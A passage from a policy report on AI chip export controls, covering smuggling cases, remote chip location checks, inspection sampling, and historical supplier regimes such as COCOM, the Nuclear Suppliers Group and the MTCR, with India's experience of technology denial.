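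In the largest known case, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The charges are still unproven. If a server with eight H100-class chips cost around $300,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, more than the Diffusion Rule would normally have allowed a middle-tier country over three years.

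Other cases involve no shipment to China. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model for their company on rented servers there. An inspector at that data centre would have found every chip in place. US officials are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought many Nvidia chips, over possible export violations. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule, which followed the Megaspeed controversy, does not name the company, and that BIS has not explained how it will measure whether the rule works.

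A simple calculation shows how much AI development that rule still permits. The limit for a data centre's Chinese customers, 12,000,000 TPP, equals about 760 H100s. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives their combined speed on 16-bit numbers, 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips perform

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

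A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule, is about 43 times larger and would take these chips more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve that time. The limit therefore stops a customer from renting a frontier training cluster without a licence.

It still allows a good deal else. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. A cluster of 760 such chips would finish that training in about five months. And if the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then in about three and a half years a cluster of this size will be able to achieve in 90 days what takes 10²⁶ operations today. The MTOPS limits became ineffective in much the same way over a similar period, though because hardware got cheaper.

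To enforce the limit, an inspector would also need contracts, ownership records and usage logs rather than a chip count, because the rule depends on who the customers and their parent companies are. A front company can rent computing power as easily as it can buy chips.

### Locating and limiting chips remotely

Several proposals would have the chip itself supply part of the evidence. The simplest is location verification. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in southern China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

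Delaying its answer can only make a chip look further from the server than it is. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and install it in a device near the server, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key. A chip that stops answering may be in China, broken or switched off, so someone still has to check in person. In 2024, CNAS considered country-level verification ready for immediate use. Companies can also build their own systems, and G42 in the UAE runs one to track its chips.

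CNAS also explains how the two stronger features in Belfield's plan could work. Limiting fast communication to a fixed number of chips would let a buyer run finished models but not link thousands of chips to train a large one. With offline licensing, a chip would slow or stop after a set amount of work until the buyer got a new licence.

Either could support a condition on AI development. In October 2023, BIS asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and suggested it might exempt such chips from some controls. But a limit on cluster size affects careful and careless developers alike. Even if it kept a middle power from training frontier models, it could not make the country's developers test the models they do train.

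The main technical weakness is that importing governments have physical access to the chips. CNAS says that manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to resist a well-funded attacker with such access. Developers are also looking for ways to train models across chips with slower connections, which would weaken a limit on communication between chips. Buyers may also distrust the features. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in government back door, as an example of what to avoid. Location checks seem the most promising of the three, because they reveal little about the user and cannot shut anything down, but they cannot detect a customer in China remotely using a chip in Malaysia.

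### How many chips an inspector has to see

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. Suppose that a share *d* of a country's chips has gone missing and inspectors check *n* chips at random. The chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one missing chip. The total number of chips hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks would be enough for 20,000 chips or 200,000. Smaller diversions are harder to detect. If only 0.1% were missing, the same sample would have about a 26% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require nearly 3,000 checks.

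The formula depends on several assumptions, and smugglers have reason to attack each of them.

- *The list is complete.* Inspectors draw the sample from a record of every chip in the country. They can't pick a chip that nobody registered.
- *The sample is random across all the chips.* Inspectors prefer to visit a few sites and check many chips at each. If the whole missing 1% belonged to one of 100 equal sites, a team that visited three sites and checked 100 chips at each would find the problem only 3% of the time.
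- *Inspectors can recognise a missing chip.* If fake serial numbers or dummy servers fooled them half the time, the 95% would fall to 78%.
- *The chips stay where inspectors saw them.* The Malaysian smuggler waited for the inspection to pass.
- *The host lets inspectors see every chip they choose.* If it can refuse, they have to treat a refusal as a missing chip, or the host will refuse whenever it has something to hide.
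- *The breach is a missing chip.* Renting computing power to a forbidden customer, or skipping a safety test, leaves every chip in place.

Where the assumptions hold, sampling is more than enough to make the buyer comply in the bargain modelled earlier, which required at least a 0.19 chance of being caught. A sample of 300 chips gives that chance when only about 35 out of 50,000 chips (0.07%) are missing.

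But the model was also based on the assumption that detection leads to a cut-off, and a supplier is unlikely to cut off a whole country over 35 chips. It would more probably punish the company that lost them, which may be able to close and reopen under another name. A supplier that wants the host government to police its own companies would have to say in advance how many missing chips would end the country's supply, and then be willing to stop shipping once that many were missing.

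## How supplier regimes held together and where outside suppliers broke them

A supplier that refuses to ship loses the sale and achieves little if another exporter takes the order. In 1979 Argentina was choosing a builder for its third nuclear power station. Canada would sell a reactor only if Argentina accepted international safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. West Germany wanted safeguards only on what it supplied, and Argentina bought the German reactor even though it cost more.

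### Why exporters undercut each other

Suppose two countries can each supply a buyer that refuses their terms. The sale is worth 10 to a country that makes it alone, or 5 to each if they share it. Once the buyer has the goods, each country suffers a harm of 7, regardless of who made the sale. The numbers are arbitrary.

If both suppliers refuse, each gets 0. If only one sells, it gets 3 (10 − 7) and the other gets −7. If both sell, each gets −2 (5 − 7). Each supplier does better by selling, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both refused.

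The result depends on how much harm the suppliers expect. If the harm is 12, neither wants to sell as long as the other refuses, but a supplier that expects to be undercut will sell first. Refusing makes sense only if a supplier is at least 71% confident that the other will refuse too. If the harm is only 3, both gain by selling and have no reason to form a regime.

Exporters can change this calculation by sharing information, which makes each more confident that the others are refusing. They can also penalise undercutting. With harm at 7, any penalty above 5 makes refusal the better choice whatever the other supplier does. Limiting the controls to the most dangerous goods helps too, because suppliers give up fewer sales for each harm they avoid. Finally, exporters can bring new suppliers into the agreement.

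### COCOM and the veto

COCOM began controlling Western exports to the Soviet bloc in 1950. By the early 1980s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, its members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland and Spain. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block it. A French company that lost a sale this way therefore had some assurance that a German one would not get it. But COCOM was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each government enforced the rules on its own companies.

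Pressure came from the United States, whose 1951 Battle Act threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents made exceptions for allies, but the threat had some influence while Western Europe was rebuilding with American money. Aid fell considerably after 1955, as Europe's trade with the East grew. In 1957 Britain abandoned the extra restrictions that COCOM's members applied to China, and other members followed.

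The allies also disagreed about the purpose of the controls. Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, writes that American officials generally wanted broader and deeper restrictions than their allies. Mastanduno's later history, *Economic Containment*, examines how the members still cooperated effectively, and emphasises American leadership, including the example Washington set at home. Washington set a poor example in the 1970s, when the United States became the largest source of requests for exceptions and so could hardly expect others to give up sales that it wanted for its own companies.

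The United States went furthest in 1982, when it tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. It applied American law to foreign subsidiaries and to companies using American technology under licence, much as its chip rules now apply to factories in Taiwan. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and the Reagan administration lifted the sanctions after about five months. The allies had not agreed that the pipeline was a danger, and applying American law to their companies did not change their view.

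The best-known breach involved much smaller sums. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The first four machines cost about $17 million. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model that it could legally export. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls.

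COCOM learned of the deal from an employee of a trading company involved in the sale, who wrote to the committee in late 1985. When COCOM asked Japan about it, Japanese officials at first accepted the company's denial. The affair became public in 1987. The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group, and the group's chairman and president resigned. The final law, passed in 1988, was milder. For three years, it banned imports from the two offending companies and stopped federal agencies from buying most Toshiba products.

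Japan tightened its export law and hired more inspectors, so the penalty probably deterred later sales. But the penalty came from the American market rather than COCOM, and it came years after the machines arrived. The Soviet navy kept the machines, though it is uncertain how much they helped, because Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter.

### Nuclear suppliers and the rule of 1992

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Their guidelines, published in 1978, listed goods that a member should export only under IAEA safeguards and urged restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The guidelines were voluntary, and members could not veto one another's sales.

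Suppliers kept competing during the negotiations. In 1974 the United States had stopped accepting new orders for enriched uranium and made some existing contracts, including Brazil's, conditional. Brazil turned to West Germany, which agreed in 1975 to supply up to eight reactors along with enrichment and plutonium-extraction technology. The United States objected, but West Germany kept the contract. By being an unreliable supplier, the United States had helped West Germany win the sale, on terms that Washington liked less.

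The 1978 guidelines left a large gap because a buyer could put an imported reactor under safeguards and still run a secret or openly uninspected plant elsewhere. Canada and the United States wanted safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, known as full-scope safeguards, but other suppliers would not agree. The stricter suppliers risked losing sales, as Argentina's choice of the German reactor in 1979 showed.

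The suppliers agreed only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found how much Iraq had built with imported equipment. By then West Germany and France had decided to require full-scope safeguards themselves. In 1992 the group made these safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to states outside the five recognised nuclear powers, and began to control dual-use goods. Members still found ways around the rule. They exempted older contracts, an exemption China used to justify more reactors for Pakistan, and in 2008 the group granted India a waiver.

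An AI safety condition would resemble full-scope safeguards more than the earlier, narrower rule, because it would cover how a country's developers train and release models, including models trained on chips the supplier had not sold. The nuclear exporters took 14 years to move from the narrower rule to full-scope safeguards, and did so after a serious failure.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union was the underlying reason nuclear controls worked. Each superpower wanted to stop its own allies from building nuclear weapons, but feared that the other would take advantage of its restraint. By acting together, they could share the burden of coercing states that resisted and avoid being exploited. This burden was manageable only because most states complied voluntarily in return for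 the benefits of the wider nuclear bargain. They support the argument with the negotiating history of the NPT and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

In explaining why the superpowers began cooperating, Coe and Vaynman emphasise the trouble that early proliferation caused inside the two alliances, such as France's split with NATO and China's with the Soviet Union. In the review forum introduced by Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to strategic parity between the superpowers and to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

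Either explanation is discouraging for a chip regime that leaves China out. Moscow helped restrain nuclear buyers because it saw their weapons as a threat to itself. China would need a similar reason to refuse chips to an AI developer that rejected safety tests, but a regime designed partly to preserve America's lead gives it a reason to sell them.

### Missiles, and Wassenaar's missing veto

The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and members should normally refuse to export these. The MTCR has no inspectors, and each member decides on its own sales. Members tell one another what they have refused and should consult before selling something similar to the same buyer.

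North Korea was not bound by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It sold Scud-type missiles to Iran, Syria and Libya, among others, and helped some customers build their own. These buyers could not get the best Western technology from North Korea, but many only wanted a missile that could reach a neighbour. The MTCR raised their costs and limited their choices but did not cut off their supply.

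The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Russia was a founding member, so the arrangement could not continue an embargo against Moscow. Members lost the power to veto one another's sales. If a member approves a sale of the more sensitive dual-use goods that another member recently refused, it must notify the group, usually after issuing the licence. The member that refused learns that its exporter has lost the order but cannot stop the sale.

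Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists require consensus, so any member can still block them. *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances, and that Russia's membership makes agreement on geopolitical questions unfeasible. Under its founding document, the arrangement will not target any state or group of states. Some governments have begun to coordinate controls informally without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

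Three years is longer than the typical gap between generations of AI chips. Wassenaar could help governments agree on what counts as an advanced chip, but it is poorly suited to keeping safety terms current or deciding whether a particular country has met them.

### Membership as a reward

The MTCR has an advantage over a simple embargo because countries can join it. Argentina joined in 1993, and South Africa and Brazil followed in 1995. All three had rocket programmes that worried the US government.

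| Country | What it gave up | What it received | What else explains the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km | Membership and closer technical and military ties with the United States | President Menem's pro-American policy, an economic crisis, civilian control of the armed forces, and the loss of foreign partners |
| South Africa | Its large rocket programme, which could have produced a space launcher or a ballistic missile | Membership, an end to missile sanctions, and better access to space technology | The end of apartheid and of the war in Angola, the dismantling of its nuclear weapons, and the launcher's poor commercial prospects |
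| Brazil | Long-range military missiles and unrestricted missile exports | Membership while keeping its space launcher, and an American waiver of sanctions over Russian rocket technology | Civilian government, reconciliation with Argentina, and a space agency that needed foreign parts |

Argentina gave up the most complete missile project, but Menem's government cancelled it in 1991, more than two years before joining the regime, and wanted good relations with Washington for reasons that went well beyond missiles. South Africa had already destroyed its nuclear weapons, so a long-range missile had little purpose. The reward of membership may have secured both decisions and encouraged more thorough dismantling, but it is unlikely to have produced either decision on its own.

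Brazil is the best evidence that the offer itself mattered. Its space agency had struggled to import parts, and the country passed an export-control law just before joining. But Brazil got the easiest terms, because it could keep a launcher whose technology would be useful in a missile. The United States still opposed foreign help for that launcher, so Brazilian engineers gained less from membership than they had hoped. A 2003 explosion at the launch site killed 21 people, and the rocket never reached orbit.

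These cases suggest that a supplier regime can sometimes strengthen people inside a government who already want to change its policy. The regime's members had something valuable to offer them and a fairly clear idea of what each country should stop doing. An AI regime could offer chips and also voting rights over standards, which might appeal to India or Brazil more than a licence would. But it is easier to verify that a country has stopped building a rocket than that it has tested its models properly.

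New members can also weaken a regime. Each one removes a possible outside supplier but adds another government whose agreement the others need. The original members have to decide whether a candidate would cause less trouble as a member or as an outside supplier.

### Whether withholding supply prevented weapons

A regime could stop its members from undercutting one another and still have little effect if buyers can make the goods themselves. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied programmes in twenty countries to build gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Most succeeded with little or no foreign help. Small teams often built basic machines within a few years, using methods that many developing countries could now use. Kemp concluded that controls on technology cannot be the main barrier to nuclear weapons and that governments should pay more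 attention to why states want them.

Many of the countries in Kemp's evidence were industrialised and had good engineers and machine shops. Making a working centrifuge is also easier than running thousands of them reliably. Iran obtained centrifuge designs in 1987 and bought parts and drawings from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but did not enrich uranium at its Natanz plant until 2006. Libya bought a great deal from the same network but never had a working plant. Export controls may have contributed to these delays, though poor management probably did too. Kemp's evidence is therefore stronger on whether a capable state can eventually build centrifuges than on how long controls can delay a less capable one.

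*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. The help gave them trained staff, materials and experience, which made a bomb seem more achievable. On this evidence, a supplier that trades peaceful technology for promises may strengthen the ability it wants to limit.

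The main objection is about causation, since a government already thinking about a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help. Fuhrmann tried to account for this statistically, but nobody can observe every government's early intentions. Counting agreements also gives a research exchange much the same weight as a reactor sale. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argues that a power programme makes secret work on weapons easier to detect and sanctions more damaging, because the state depends on foreign fuel and equipment.

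Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because help may both increase what a country can do and give suppliers more to withdraw. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the country still needs the supplier after learning from the first deliveries.

Applied to AI, Kemp's argument seems weakest for chips. Governments built centrifuges with small teams and 1960s technology, whereas no country can currently make a leading AI chip alone. The argument applies better to adapting a model that somebody else has trained, which may take only a small team and a few chips. Fuhrmann's argument applies to the skilled staff, data centres and developers that a chip deal creates. These would remain after a cut-off, but the country would still need newer chips, at least while Nvidia's keep improving and nobody else sells a comparable one.

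### What the other chip suppliers want

Washington can impose terms on the sale of Nvidia's chips by itself. It needs other governments mainly to keep outside suppliers weak. Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines and South Korean memory would help China make more chips, which a buyer that refused the safety terms could then order instead of Nvidia's.

Huawei, the most important outside supplier, already uses parts that leaked out of the Western supply chain. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, that found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled both. Epoch estimates that old stocks of Samsung memory and smuggled memory will go into about 510,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei makes in 2026, or roughly a third.

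American allies would struggle to copy US controls even if they wanted to. According to Allen and Goldston, they generally have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and most of their controls on how buyers use goods concern weapons or military purposes. They can add items to their national control lists. The Netherlands did this for chipmaking machines in 2023 under an EU provision covering public security and human rights, and Japan added 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law. The Netherlands might be able to justify an AI safety condition on public-security grounds, but Japan or South Korea would probably need new legislation.

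Their commercial interests also differ from Washington's. ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, and China's ambassador to the Netherlands has warned of consequences for following American policy. Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and has gone further than the others in restricting advanced chips for China. Chatham House adds that Washington's frequent policy changes disrupt industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. A government that closes a market at American request also risks embarrassment if Washington reopens it a year later.

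A safety condition on middle powers would cost these suppliers less than a ban on sales to China, because most buyers would presumably agree to it. But the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are middle powers themselves. They would want to know whether the condition applied to their own developers, and they could demand an exemption in return for joining.

### Chinese chips and rented computing

China may supply AI computing without safety terms, as North Korea supplied missiles without the terms of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). How much this matters depends on how many chips China can make, how good they are, and whether it can spare any for other countries.

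Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 to match, on paper, the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to match that of 23 million H100s. But if Huawei exported 5% of its total to one middle power, that country would get the equivalent of 44,000 H100s, close to the 50,000 that the Diffusion Rule would normally have allowed a country over three years.

Huawei's chips lag Nvidia's by several years. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The newer Ascend 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed in 8-bit calculations but similar memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data in and out of memory. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's far more powerful B300. At those prices, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic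 per dollar and about the same bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's better software widens the gap in practice.

Running a model often depends more on bandwidth, while training one depends more on arithmetic, so Chinese chips are a better substitute when a government wants to run existing models than when a company wants to train a new one. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips and use more domestic chips to run the trained models.

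Chinese buyers want nearly every AI chip Huawei makes. The Ascend 910C had sold out in China by August 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a single data centre, half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei recently raised that chip's price by 60%. Smaller Chinese chipmakers seem to have little to spare too. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) also describes price changes at Cambricon and attributes the increases mainly to memory costs.

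Huawei has sent mixed signals about exporting its AI chips. In June 2026 it was considering Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026), and it has also explored Malaysia and Egypt. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put its global plans on hold by September. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman, said Huawei was far from meeting Chinese demand and had no plans for a full expansion abroad for the time being, according to Huxiu.

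Malaysia may still become an important exception. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Malaysian government was leaning towards Huawei's 910C chip for a national AI project worth about $494 million. It had not yet signed anything, and the number of chips was unclear. In 2025 Washington had warned that using this chip anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. No government had yet openly defied that warning, so a Malaysian purchase would test whether the United States would enforce it against a state.

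Huawei can also sell computing power without selling chips. On 30 November 2026 its cloud company began renting clusters of Ascend 950s to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can sustain a training job for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. Renting lets Huawei win foreign customers with a limited number of chips and move the capacity to other users later.

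The shortage would make a very large rental difficult. The training run of 10²⁶ operations considered earlier takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. With Ascend 950DTs, at half the speed per chip and the same efficiency, it would need about 58,000 chips, or 18% of Epoch's estimate of that year's production. A smaller run, or a service for using finished models, would be much easier to supply.

Huawei's position may not improve quickly. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. A country that wants to train frontier models will probably have no good Chinese alternative before then,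 but one that is content to run older models may have one sooner.

American policy towards China affects how soon that happens. Chinese companies need fewer Huawei chips when they can buy Nvidia's, so relaxing the controls on China could free Huawei's chips for export to countries that reject American terms. So far Beijing has limited this effect. By the time Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). But Beijing is also backing a campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad, and could decide to supply a few strategically useful foreign customers before some domestic ones.

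## India's response to technology denial and conditional access, 1974 to 2018

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began as a response to India's 1974 nuclear test, but by 2018 India had joined the other three main supplier regimes. In between, suppliers cut India off, sold it less than it had asked for, sold it a computer under American guard, and finally offered it nuclear trade in return for promises. Few middle powers have faced so many kinds of terms for so long, and people still disagree about what the terms achieved.

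### The 1974 test and the meaning of "peaceful"

The plutonium in India's 1974 device came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay. Canada supplied the reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water that allowed it to run on natural uranium. The American contract of March 1960, which the State Department (1970) quoted in a telegram to its New Delhi embassy, limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Canada's fuel terms also restricted the plutonium to peaceful purposes. But according to an American document published by the National Security Archive, India's own Atomic Energy Commission would audit the fuel once a year, and Canada could ask for a joint audit.

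The American contract did not specify whether a peaceful purpose could include an explosion. This was a real question because the United States was then testing nuclear explosives to release natural gas. In 1970 Washington told India in writing that it would not regard any nuclear explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful. India did not accept this reading. It exploded its device on 18 May 1974 and called the test a peaceful experiment. Schneider (1974), an American diplomat in New Delhi, acknowledged the disagreement in a cable sent the same day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, and found no deception in India's earlier public statements.

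The 2024 American data-centre programme left a similar gap by not defining "safe and secure use", so a government could promise it and supply its own definition.

*Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022), a history of India's nuclear programme, shows that other countries reacted unevenly to India's 1974 nuclear test. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once. But in June 1974 aid donors pledged India $1.4 billion, $200 million more than the year before, because high oil prices had hurt its economy. Canada then spent a year negotiating a return to its unfinished power reactors in Rajasthan. India was willing to accept stronger safeguards, and the two sides initialled an agreement in March 1976, but Canada abandoned it two months later.

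The Soviet Union supplied 200 tonnes of heavy water on the condition that India accept international safeguards and promise not to use material from the plants using the water in a weapon or any other nuclear explosive. Within about two years of its 1974 test, India had therefore accepted, for particular plants, an explicit ban on explosions that the CIRUS contract lacked. But it refused full-scope safeguards. When Indian officials heard in 1977 that the NSG might invite India to join, they decided to decline because they saw membership as a way of bringing India into the NPT indirectly.

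The longest dispute concerned fuel for two American-built power reactors at Tarapur. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply the fuel, but a 1978 American law required full-scope safeguards for nuclear exports, including those under existing agreements. India refused to accept them and said the United States was breaking its contract. President Carter overrode the law in 1980 to send two shipments. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by agreeing that France would supply the fuel instead, for peaceful use only.

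Sarkar argues that the settlement also included an informal understanding that India would not test again, though this understanding is hard to trace in the documents. India had been preparing a test site since February 1981 but did not test until 1998. If Sarkar is right, a limited bargain over two reactors achieved more than the demand for safeguards on all of India's nuclear facilities. But India had other reasons not to test, including the likely reaction abroad.

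The cut-off did not stop weapons work. CIRUS kept running until 2010, and a second reactor, Dhruva, became India's largest source of weapon-grade plutonium after it started up in 1985. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons proliferation, reports that a German broker smuggled India enough heavy water to start three large reactors free of inspection. The civil programme suffered more. It had relied on Canadian designs and help, and Indian engineers had to finish the second Rajasthan reactor and the first Madras reactor by themselves, connecting them to the grid in 1980 and 1983.

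### The supercomputer India bought and the one it built

In 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi asked President Reagan for a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Weapons designers used the same machines, and some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* describes a year of deadlock over safeguards, followed by a tentative agreement in December 1986.

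India had wanted a two-processor Cray X-MP/24. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, it settled in October 1987 for a less powerful model. That model, the X-MP/14, had one processor. K. Natwar Singh, a minister, told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the smaller machine met India's needs and that its processor was identical to those in the larger one.

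The Cray went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research and kept it under direct American security until 1994. According to an article on Magzter, Jagadish Shukla, a climate scientist who tells the story in a memoir, calls some of the American terms "humiliating stipulations".

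American guards could make sure that the Cray was used to forecast the weather, but they had no control over India's other computers. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which worked on nuclear weapons, and a defence research group both developed their own supercomputers after the American terms barred them from using the Cray.

The government also founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build a civilian supercomputer. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* names two main motives: the delays in getting a Cray, and a belief that India had the talent to do without one. C-DAC had three years and about $12 million, not much more than the roughly $10 million list price of the Cray X-MP/14. It delivered the PARAM 8000 in mid-1991, on time and within budget.

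Many Indian accounts treat PARAM as a complete answer to the American refusal. The Better India, for example, claims that it reached 5 gigaflops (billion arithmetic operations a second) and was the second-fastest computer in the world. Patnaik's figures are much lower. The machine linked 256 processors, each with a theoretical peak of 4.25 million operations a second (megaflops):

256 × 4.25 ≈ 1,090 megaflops, or about 1.1 gigaflops

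PARAM sustained between 100 and 200 megaflops in real applications. A single Cray X-MP processor had a theoretical peak of a little over 200 megaflops, so the two-processor model that India could not buy had a peak of somewhat more than 400. PARAM's theoretical peak was more than twice that, but in practice it probably performed at about the level of one or two Cray processors. A stricter comparison would require running the same program on both machines, since Crays also ran below their peak. PARAM was also harder to use, because programmers had to divide each job among hundreds of processors.

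This was still a considerable achievement for a new organisation, and it came only about four years after the refusal. But Cray's machines had also improved in that time, and the largest version of its Y-MP, introduced in 1988, had a peak speed above 2.5 gigaflops. India no longer depended on Cray, but it still depended on foreign chipmakers, because C-DAC imported all its chips. The PARAM 8000 used British transputers, processors designed to work in large groups, and when C-DAC found these too slow, it added American processors from Intel.

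Meanwhile, India had tried to buy another Cray. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints a 1993 *Washington Post* article by Stuart Auerbach about the $10 million supercomputer, which was still sitting in Cray's Wisconsin factory. India had withdrawn in December 1992 after two years of argument in Washington over how to keep the machine out of nuclear weapons research. By then the machine's technology was 11 years old and nobody else wanted it.

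By 1996 the United States had relaxed its controls and Cray was looking for Indian customers again. PARAM may have contributed to this, but the United States was raising its limits for everyone as ordinary computers improved. India then went back to importing its most powerful machines. *India Installs Multi-Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers* (Feldman, 2018) reports that the country's two fastest computers in January 2018 were both Crays, one of them at the weather centre that had received the X-MP/14.

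### An engine without the know-how

Cryogenic rocket engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which are hard to handle because they must stay extremely cold. They produce more thrust per kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines, and the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted one to put heavy communications satellites into orbit. In 1991 it agreed to buy two engines, and the technology to make more, from Glavkosmos, a Soviet and later Russian space agency.

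In May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both organisations. According to an American statement published by the Federation of American Scientists, all members of the MTCR had found the deal inconsistent with its guidelines, so American law required sanctions. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) reports that one ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, had expected this, but colleagues seem not to have shared the worry.

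Indians objected that the cryogenic engine was poorly suited to missiles. According to The Wire, fuelling such an engine and loading it onto a rocket takes days, and armed forces need missiles they can launch at short notice. The objection was sound for this engine, but the broader American concern had some basis because India's rocket and missile programmes shared people. Sarkar notes that A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a leading rocket engineer, moved from ISRO to the defence research organisation in the early 1980s to work on ballistic missiles. Refusing the technology did little to slow India's long-range Agni missile, which first flew in 1989 and did not use cryogenic engines.

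The United States imposed sanctions, but it changed Russia's mind largely by offering more than India did. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*, it offered Russia access to the commercial satellite market and a part in the US space station. In July 1993 Russia agreed to supply India with finished engines only. Yuri Koptev, the head of Russia's space agency, told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India, as India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reported.

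India eventually received seven engines for flight. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported a minister's assurance that no technology came with them, but also quoted an ISRO scientist who said the agency had already received drawings. If so, some technology was transferred before the ban on transfers took effect.

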